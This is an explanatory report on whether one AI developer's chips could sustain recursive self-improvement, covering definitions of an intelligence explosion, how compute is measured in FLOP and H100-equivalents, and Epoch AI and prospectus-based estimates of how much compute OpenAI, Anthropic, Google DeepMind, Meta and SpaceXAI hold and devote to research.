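# Whether one company's computing power could support a rapidly self-improving AI

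## What the question asks and how computing power is counted

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which can then help more. The companies that build the most capable models already delegate part of their research to them. This work runs on specialised chips, which are expensive and scarce, and chip production, power supply and financing limit how fast a company can add more. The first question is whether the chips that one company has today would be enough for the process to speed up by itself, without more chips or people. If they would, the second question is whether that company could pull so far ahead that no rival would catch up.

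People on both sides of this argument use "self-improvement" to mean different things, and they measure computing power in different units, which can give figures that differ tenfold for the same machines.

### From Good's argument to four separate claims

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the original idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

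Good's passage uses the word "unquestionably" but does not allow for two possible limits on how quickly machines could design better successors. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, so that ever better designers only keep the old pace. Or a new design might need a month of testing on a very large computer, and a cleverer designer would still have to wait that long.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and probably with coining it, in work from 2001 onwards that extended Good's argument. Its meaning has since changed. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine economists who wrote that paper, sorted the current uses in a note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and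 Elon Musk apply the phrase to any feedback from models to better models. Favaro and Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, reserve it for fully autonomous improvement. Nathan Lambert requires the feedback to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. So one person can say that recursive self-improvement has begun and another that it is years away, even if they agree on the facts.

Cunningham and colleagues stopped using the phrase as a technical term and defined four narrower terms. The weakest is a feedback loop, where a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time. R&D automatability is much stronger. It means that AI can improve technology on its own at least as well as human researchers can, at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still employ researchers because of regulation or slow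 adoption. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to make progress speed up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow. An intelligence explosion, in the paper's strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

A little algebra shows how far apart these are. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, roughly how much capability a given amount of computing buys, and let Ȧ stand for the speed at which A improves. Hold people and chips fixed, and suppose that a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by ε%. Then

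Ȧ = k · A^ε, and the growth rate is Ȧ/A = k · A^(ε−1).

If A quadruples when ε is 0.5, the growth rate halves and progress fizzles out. If ε is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, which is ordinary exponential growth. If ε is 1.5, the growth rate doubles, which is self-sustaining acceleration. The number ε combines all the ways today's algorithms affect future progress, including ideas getting harder to find, which slows it, and better models doing more of the research, which speeds it up.

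Full automation of research therefore does not guarantee acceleration, since ε can still be below 1. Acceleration does not guarantee an explosion either. If ε stayed at 1.5, a quantity that began by growing at 30% a year would become infinite in under seven years, but Cunningham and colleagues see no reason for ε to stay constant. It can fall as soon as some input runs short, and the acceleration would then be short-lived.

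Computing power is one of the "outside inputs". Self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips, is called a software intelligence explosion, and the question about one company's chips concerns this version. In a wider loop, better AI earns money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already at work inside AI firms, and they model it separately. The wider loop matters a great deal to a real company, but it doesn't determine whether the chips the company already has would be enough.

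### Totals and speeds

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. Training a language model consists almost entirely of these operations. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a fleet of chips.

The common spelling "FLOPS" is ambiguous because the final S can stand for "per second" or mark a plural. Chip makers use "teraFLOPS" for a speed, while someone who writes that a model "took 10^25 FLOPS" means a total. Confusing the two over a 90-day job gives an error of a factor of about 7.8 million, the number of seconds in 90 days.

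The example from here on is an imaginary fleet of a million H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, and it has become the industry's unit for counting computing power.

### Precision, peak speed and utilisation

The speed of an H100 chip depends first on how many bits it uses for each number. AI work mostly uses 16 or 8 bits, and the newest chips can use as few as 4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but the arithmetic faster. NVIDIA's (2022) description of the H100's design says that going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the throughput.

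NVIDIA's product page lists the standard version of the chip at 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) at 8 bits and 1,979 at 16 bits. Both figures are starred, and according to the footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, starred figures assume "sparsity" and are halved without it. Sparsity lets the chip skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern, and work that doesn't use it is called "dense". The dense peaks are therefore 1,979 teraFLOPS at 8 bits and about 989 at 16 bits.

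The number 1,979 is both the H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity and its 8-bit speed without it. Anyone who copies it from the product page as the 16-bit speed without sparsity overstates that speed by a factor of two. The version of the H100 also matters, because the NVL is about 16% slower than the standard one.

These are all peak speeds, which a chip would reach only if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. In a real job, chips wait for data from memory, wait for each other, and sit idle while engineers restart a run after a failure. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is called its utilisation, which specification sheets don't list. The example below assumes 40%, a round figure for a large training run, not a measurement of any company's fleet.

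For a million H100s, then, the dense peak is about 2e21 FLOP/s at 8 bits (a 2 followed by 21 zeros) and about 1e21 at 16 bits. Ninety days at 40% of the 16-bit peak come to

1,000,000 chips × 989e12 FLOP/s × 7.78 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3e27 FLOP.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, the model it released in 2023, but outsiders estimate it at around 2e25 FLOP. The fleet's output over 90 days would equal about 150 training runs of that size, each using about 6,500 chips. The table shows the same output counted in other ways.

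| Basis for one million H100s | Speed (FLOP/s) | Total over 90 days (FLOP) | Runs of GPT-4's estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak with sparsity | 4.0e21 | 3.1e28 | about 1,540 |
| 8-bit dense peak | 2.0e21 | 1.5e28 | about 770 |
| 16-bit dense peak | 9.9e20 | 7.7e27 | about 385 |
| 8-bit at 40% utilisation | 7.9e20 | 6.2e27 | about 310 |
| 16-bit at 40% utilisation | 4.0e20 | 3.1e27 | about 150 |

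The top row is ten times the bottom row, though no row is false. The top row is the product page's figure multiplied by a million, while the bottom row is closer to what an engineer would expect from the machines. Even without sparsity, a peak figure at 8 bits is five times a working figure at 16 bits. Changing utilisation alone has a smaller effect. The last row would be about 115 runs at 30% utilisation and about 190 at 50%.

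The figure of 150 GPT-4s is so large partly because GPT-4 is an old model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP. The same 90 days would cover only six training runs of that size.

Four-bit arithmetic could widen the spread further. The H100's specification stops at 8 bits, whereas Nvidia's later Blackwell chips also have a 4-bit mode, so a comparison between the two generations depends on whether anyone uses that mode. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report published before 2026 by the think tank Institute for Progress, found no evidence at the time that developers were using Blackwell's low-precision features at scale. It estimated that if the United States sold H200 chips (H100s with more memory) to China without restriction, the American advantage in computing power would shrink to between 6.7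 times and 1.2 times. Where it fell in that range would depend on two factors, one of which is 4-bit adoption.

### H100-equivalents and what they leave out

Most large fleets mix several kinds of chip. Google designs its own, the TPU, Amazon has Trainium, and most other companies buy several generations of Nvidia chips at once. To add them up, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts each chip to H100-equivalents, or H100e. It divides the chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed.

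Anyone can check the unit against published specifications, and because it compares peak speeds, it doesn't require an estimate of utilisation. But a fleet of a million H100e may not contain a single H100. If its chips have a different ratio of 16-bit to 8-bit speed than the H100, the table's 16-bit rows will be inaccurate for that fleet.

A larger gap in the H100e count is that it leaves out memory. A standard H100 reads its memory at 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to NVIDIA, and an 8-bit number occupies one byte, so the chip could do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number. Training keeps the chip busy because each number fetched is used in many operations. Running a finished model for one user would leave nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, because to produce each word or word fragment it must fetch the model's stored numbers and use each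 for only about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Operators reduce this problem by serving many requests in one batch, but memory often remains the limit. The H100 NVL, for example, counts as only 0.84 of a standard H100, yet it reads memory 16% faster and holds 94 gigabytes rather than 80.

Links between chips matter for the same reason. Large models do not fit on one chip, so the chips running them constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's fast link moves 900 gigabytes per second between neighbouring H100s, while the ordinary server connection moves 128. A million well-connected chips can train one very large model, but the same chips scattered over twenty sites would struggle to, even though their H100e is the same. The scattered chips could still run a great many small experiments.

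Epoch AI acknowledges most of this. It warns that an H100e from an AMD chip may be more or less useful than one from a TPU, depending on memory, bandwidth and software stability, and that the conversion is most accurate for training. It has also begun to publish a separate index for running models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages reported that the capacity to run AI agents, as measured by that index, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. An automated researcher is a running model, so a company's capacity to run such researchers may be growing nearly twice as fast as its H100e count.

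Some chips exist but are not yet running because they still have to be shipped, installed in racks, and supplied with power and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between Nvidia booking a sale and the chip going live. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, a fleet counted by deliveries would be 1.1 to 1.6 times as large as the fleet in operation.

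### Gigawatts and dollars

Companies seldom say how many chips they have. They are more willing to discuss electric power and money, and most H100e figures are derived from figures for one or the other.

Power is the more direct route. An H100 by itself draws up to 700 watts, but it sits in a server with other processors, fans and network gear, so Epoch AI allows 1,453 watts for each one installed. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 servers needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e, or about 830 watts per H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 needs about 1,330 watts per H100e. The example fleet would therefore draw about 1.45 gigawatts if it were all H100s, 1.33 if all Trainium2, and 0.83 if all GB200s. The mix of Nvidia chips that Epoch attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025 provides about 945 H100e per megawatt, so a fleet with that mix would need a little under 1.1 gigawatts.

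That is IT power, the electricity the computing equipment itself draws. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much, because it also runs cooling and loses some electricity in conversion. The same fleet can therefore be described as 1.1 gigawatts or as 1.2 to 1.8 gigawatts. Announcements often don't specify which measure they use. When OpenAI disclosed its total capacity in gigawatts, Epoch had to guess, and its model assumes a 90% chance that the company meant IT power.

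A published world total shows how imprecise these figures can be. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million H100e and more than 10 gigawatts of power. Dividing 10 gigawatts by 15 million gives about 670 watts per H100e, less than even the GB200 needs. Either the actual power is several gigawatts above 10, or the 10 gigawatts leave out part of the equipment.

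Spending on computing power can mean rent or construction cost, and confusing the two is another source of error. For rent, Epoch AI used an effective price of $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour in 2024, with a middle value of about $1.95. A year has 8,760 hours, so renting a million H100e would cost about $17 billion a year, within a range of $13 billion to $22 billion. A reported cloud bill can also be converted into a number of chips, but the bill covers a whole year, and a fleet may double or triple in that time. To estimate how many chips were running in December, the estimator has to guess how the fleet grew during the year.

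Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, for a time the largest known, had about 700,000 H100e, 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. Based on this one site, construction costs roughly $50,000 per H100e, or $50 billion for the example fleet, due before the first training run starts.

Comparing two estimates of the same fleet gives some idea of the error. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power both from its gigawatts and from its cloud spending. The two results differed by about 6% for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the estimate from spending was nearly a third higher. For other fleets, Epoch AI starts either from chip sellers' revenue, which it divides among buyers using analysts' estimates and capital spending, or from satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its figures for Nvidia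 chips as the firmest and those for Trainium chips as the weakest. Published H100e figures are perhaps accurate to within a third, and some are less accurate.

Counting the chips a company owns instead of the chips it uses can change its total more than any conversion rate. For self-improvement, the relevant total is the chips it uses. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they run on, while Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use much of what Google owns because Google rents it to others or needs it elsewhere.

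### What the computing power is for

A developer's chips do four kinds of work. The best known is the final training run, the single long job that produces a model for release. The second is experiments, which include small runs to test an idea, medium runs to see whether the idea still works at a larger size, failed runs, and training runs for models that nobody outside the company sees. The third is running finished models for the company's own research, where they write code, design experiments and read results. The fourth is running finished models for customers. The last two both use inference compute, the general term for computing power spent running a finished model, but the research use contributes to the self-improvement loop while serving customers brings in revenue.

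Outsiders tend to think of the first kind, which may be small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape the weights (the stored numbers) of a public product. If the example fleet did only research and split its time the same way, its 150 GPT-4s' worth of computing over 90 days would divide into about 15 for the released model and 135 for experiments. Serving customers as well would reduce both numbers.

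The same paper's survey of the evidence lists "No data available" for the third kind of work, inference compute used in research, and the economists ask the companies to publish the figures. The gap matters because a workforce of automated researchers would run on this share of computing power, and experiments need the same chips.

A company can, within limits, move chips from one use to another. It could stop serving customers for a month and use all its chips for research, but it would lose that month's revenue. It could not redirect some of the computing power that appears to be its own, though. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own clients, and Epoch AI points out that the developer may have no operational control over those machines. Whether they are counted changes the estimates for these two companies by 10 to 25%.

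### Algorithmic efficiency

How much a company gets from its computing depends on its chips and on how well it uses them. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second factor. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If reaching that level took 2e25 FLOP with last year's methods and takes 1e25 with this year's, efficiency has doubled.

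Their illustration uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The computation needed to train a model that matches its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. For the example fleet of a million chips, doubling efficiency has the same effect on training as adding another million chips. In the 90 days it needs to train 150 models of GPT-4's quality with the original methods, the fleet could train 300, with no new hardware or extra electricity. A software intelligence explosion would consist of such doublings arriving faster and faster on the same machines.

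Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from a factor of about 3 a year, for the main training stage alone, to a factor of 10 a year for the whole process of making a model. The rate also seems to depend on model size. Cunningham and colleagues also report an estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models, so some of the gain appears only in large training runs. If that is right, algorithms and chips are not fully separate inputs, and a company with a fixed fleet of chips could not count on the rate of progress the industry recorded while its fleets were growing.

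## How much computing power each company has and what it is used for

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, may have had fewer available at the end of 2025 than OpenAI, which owns almost none and rents from cloud companies. The computing power a laboratory could put into self-improvement also depends on how it divides its chips between research and serving customers.

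### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Google held about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) came from its own TPUs. The other hyperscalers got most of their computing power from Nvidia chips.

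Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers held 63% of the world total in early 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta held about 2.3 million H100e of this, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the table below, the figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and for everyone else, come from subtraction.

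| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | about 25% |
| Meta | about 2.3 | about 11% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 7 | about 35% |
| Chinese companies | about 1 | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | just under 5 | about 24% |

The Chinese share has fallen over time, and Chinese companies together own less computing power than any one of the top American hyperscalers. The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Adding 100,000 H100s would increase the Chinese total by about a tenth, and the same number of A100s, an older chip, would add less.

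"Everyone else" is mostly smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The biggest, CoreWeave, runs 850 megawatts of data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also lists projects backed by governments outside the United States. These projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of those chips too.

Epoch AI counts a company as owning the chips it controls, even if outside investors or a property developer legally own part of them. It counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership data.

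The hyperscalers use their chips in three ways, and Epoch AI can't tell which takes the most. They rent chips to other companies (except Meta, which has no cloud business), supply their own AI laboratories, and run AI in their existing products. The last use is substantial. For example, the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Instagram are now large transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. These systems earn Meta a great deal of money, and they use chips that would otherwise go to its AI laboratory.

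### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the computing power of the five developers that Epoch AI believes have the most. The estimates cover everything each developer runs, including research, training and serving customers.

| Laboratory | Median estimate for December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that the company disclosed |
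| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, less other uses |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's memo, cloud bills, one known campus |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, less other uses |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Two known data centres |

To get the intervals, Epoch AI chose a plausible range for each uncertain input, such as the mix of chips in a fleet, and drew many random combinations from those ranges. The median is the middle result, and 90% of the results lie inside the interval. Epoch AI says some of the ranges involve guesswork, so the intervals are approximate.

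OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. Epoch AI converted the gigawatts into a number of chips and checked the result against OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion.

SpaceXAI, called xAI before SpaceX bought it, has the narrowest interval. It ran most of its computing in two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which together had about 550,000 H100e. The remaining uncertainty is about smaller sites in Portland and Georgia and chips it may have rented.

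An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's. That is weak evidence because it is a competitor's guess, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added many of its chips late in the year. Anthropic then had at least the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, around 500,000 H100e, and was renting many more chips elsewhere from Amazon and Google.

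Epoch AI had to estimate Google DeepMind's computing power from Google's total. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 4 million would have been running if chips take three months to install. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to Google Cloud. But that half includes chips that run Gemini, DeepMind's model, for business customers, and Epoch AI counts those as DeepMind's. The other half includes chips for recommender systems and other products unrelated to DeepMind. Google has not published either amount. DeepMind uses more than half of Google's chips only if running Gemini for cloud customers takes more computing power than Google's internal work unrelated to DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses less than half. The interval in the table runs from about a quarter to nearly two thirds of the 4 million H100e that would have been running.

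The number of chips Meta owns is also a poor measure of how many it uses for frontier AI. Outside analysts thought that Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg made frontier AI a priority and promised Meta's new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", so frontier AI's share has probably risen. Meta also began renting computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and its laboratory may eventually use more chips than Meta owns.

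The order of the five laboratories is only partly certain. OpenAI and DeepMind could easily change places. Epoch AI considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind", even though Anthropic's interval overlaps with OpenAI's. Overlapping estimates can still have a clear order if they share a source of error. Epoch AI's notes on ownership give the example of two companies that buy Nvidia chips. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than analysts think, both estimates are too high, but the larger buyer is still the larger. The same presumably applies to two fleets whose computing power Epoch AI estimated from gigawatts.

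Together the five medians come to about 6.1 million H100e. Between 12 and 16 million were running worldwide at the time, depending on how long installation takes, so the five laboratories used between 38% and 51% of the world's working AI chips. Others were using a large part of the world's supply, and a laboratory with enough money could still outbid them for it. Whether that will remain possible matters for the argument that computing power would hold self-improvement back.

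### Growth since 2023 and plans for 2026 and 2027

OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. Its electrical power roughly tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. In 2023 OpenAI got about 500 H100e from each megawatt, a little over half as many as in 2025. The world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of it grew.

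No comparable table exists yet for 2026, and the figures for this year are plans, forecasts and bills. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. For 2027, OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With newer chips, that would again roughly quadruple OpenAI's computing power, to around 7 million H100e. If the forecast is right, OpenAI alone will have more computing power at the end of 2026 than all five laboratories had a year earlier.

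Since December 2025, Anthropic has agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. This gave Anthropic about half of SpaceXAI's December 2025 computing power and increased Anthropic's own total by a quarter. SpaceXAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, but SpaceX now rents capacity to Google as well, so the size of its data centres no longer shows how much computing power its own laboratory uses.

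Anthropic's spending gives the clearest view of growth in 2026. The company spent about $3.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second, based on figures in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and the company's half-year total. Spending reached about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The nine-month total was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

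The number of chips probably grew more slowly than the bill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, paid for capacity under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic has not disclosed the difference in price. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, and Anthropic used none in the second quarter, then its computing power grew by only about a third while its bill grew by almost 80%.

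The second-quarter bill of $5.6 billion allows a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. At Epoch AI's range of rental prices for 2024, that amount would pay for between 1.0 and 1.7 million H100e for three months, a range that includes Epoch AI's December median of 1.19 million. This mildly supports the estimate, though prices in 2026 were different and the bill covers some infrastructure besides chips.

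### How the laboratories divide their computing power

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and serving its roughly one billion users. R&D had the larger share in 2024, but the computing power used for it still grew a great deal in 2025. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e, more than twice its entire fleet a year earlier.

Experiments probably take most of the research half, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. If final training runs still took a tenth of research computing power, the share Cunningham and colleagues cite for 2024, OpenAI was using roughly 90,000 H100e for them at the end of 2025 and 780,000 for the rest of its research. Nobody outside the company knows whether that share has changed. It could have, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, has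 taken a growing part of training.

Anthropic became the first of the large independent laboratories to make its accounts public when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. A company must publish this prospectus before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down that spending.

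| Use of computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The 27% is an upper bound because it counts the whole cost of serving paying customers as computing cost. Anthropic runs all its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them between training, research and customers. The last category in the accounts also combines experiments with staff use of Claude, including by researchers. The accounts therefore do not show how much inference compute goes into research.

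OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose from about half to two thirds in a year. Their research fleets may therefore be closer in size than their total fleets. Two thirds of Anthropic's December 2025 fleet would be about 790,000 H100e, compared with 870,000 for OpenAI's research fleet. This comparison applies a split from the first half of 2026 to chips from the end of 2025 and assumes that a dollar buys as much computing power for research as for serving customers, so a 10% gap is well within the error.

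Anthropic put two thirds of its computing power into research, although it reports in its prospectus that it has more demand than it has computing power to serve. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion from at most $2.4 billion of computing for paying customers, or nearly $7 for each dollar. An extra dollar of computing might have earned less than that average, but a company interested only in that year's profit would probably still have moved some chips from research to customers. When demand exceeded capacity in the third quarter, Anthropic instead rented more chips at a higher price. Its managers evidently think research is worth a lot of lost revenue, perhaps because customers would leave if its models fell behind.

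### The contracts behind Anthropic's chips

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Most of the chips it used in 2026 were therefore booked in 2024 and 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of what it is now. A sudden research breakthrough would not make chips already on order arrive sooner. The company could buy more at short notice only if someone had chips to spare, and it would pay a higher price for them.

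The table shows the main agreements. The terms are from Tom's Hardware's summary, except the amount for Google, which is the larger figure Anthropic gave in an amended prospectus on 2 November.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | Only if Broadcom defaults |
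| Google | TPUs | about $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
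| Nscale | Nvidia | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
| AMD | AMD | probably more than $20 billion | first chips in 2027 | Only if AMD commits a serious breach |

Rijo reported that Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. That total excludes the AMD deal and another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on TPUs delivered between 2028 and 2031, because neither has a fixed price. The payments run until 2045. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, compared with a third-quarter bill of about $40 billion at an annual rate.

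Anthropic must pay for most of this capacity even if it doesn't use it. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters saw an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus with commitments of at least $518 billion, and reported that about 80% of them were non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The total has since grown and its composition has changed, so the 80% figure may no longer be accurate.

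The SpaceXAI contract is unusual because either side can end it. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as it spent each month on all its computing in the third quarter. Once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027, SpaceXAI, a competitor, could take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity with only 90 days' notice.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic and buy its models, but they also compete with it. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reported. To depend on them less, it has begun to lease data centres more directly, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. It will still rely on partners to find the land and power and manage the buildings.

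### What a company could turn to research

Suppose a company became convinced that AI systems could speed up their own development and moved all its computing power to research. OpenAI already uses about half of its computing power for research, so its research computing would roughly double. Anthropic used at least 66% for research in the first half of 2026, so its research computing would increase by a factor of at most 1.5.

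A laboratory that stopped serving customers and moved all its computing power to research would gain only the research capacity it could otherwise expect within half a year. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so a doubling takes six months. At the same rate, growth would give Anthropic the same 1.5-fold increase as shutting down its products in about three and a half months. If self-improvement needed ten times today's research computing, shutting down the products would fall far short.

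A company could quickly switch the chips that serve its customers to running a thousand copies of an AI researcher, because that is almost the same job as answering a thousand customers. Those chips would be less useful for a single huge training run, especially if the company rents them from several suppliers in different places.

If Anthropic stopped offering Claude to customers, it would lose its revenue, which was $17.0 billion in the third quarter. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Many build their own products on Claude, and they would move to a competitor and might not come back. That competitor would then have more money for chips.

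Anthropic could probably afford to do research at full capacity for a few months, but not for several years. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Over the next year it has $70 billion of commitments due and would spend perhaps $20 billion on staff and other costs, judging by its third-quarter expenses excluding computing and a one-off charge for donations. A year with no revenue would therefore use up about two thirds of its cash and short-term investments, and more if it kept renting chips at short notice. Much larger payments would follow, and investors who had lent or promised money on the strength of its sales might refuse to provide more.

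Anthropic's long contracts prevent it from saving money when it has no customers, but because the chips are already paid for or owed, moving them to research adds little to the bill. Suppliers are a greater danger. A cloud company that saw Anthropic close its products and put all its chips into research would have good reason to ask why, and three of Anthropic's largest suppliers have laboratories that would want the same chips.

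Google could expand its research computing the most. If about 4 million of its H100e were running at the end of 2025, DeepMind used around 1.6 million of them, some of which were serving Gemini to customers. Assuming that DeepMind uses half its computing for research, as OpenAI did, Google could in principle increase its research computing about fivefold without buying more chips, compared with twofold for OpenAI. On the same assumption, Meta could increase its research computing about 4.6-fold if all of its 2.3 million H100e were running.

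To move all its chips to AI research, Meta would have to switch off the systems that place advertisements, which pay for nearly everything else it does. Google would have to do the same and also take chips back from cloud customers, including Anthropic, to which it has promised capacity until 2033. A partial shift is much more plausible. If Google moved only a quarter of the chips that DeepMind doesn't use, it would gain the equivalent of about 600,000 H100 chips for research, roughly as much computing power as SpaceXAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025.

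## Estimates of the largest training runs and how laws use them

Laws that single out the most powerful AI models mostly do so by the compute used to train each model, a much narrower measure than the total computing power of a company's chips. Leading developers rarely publish their models' training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

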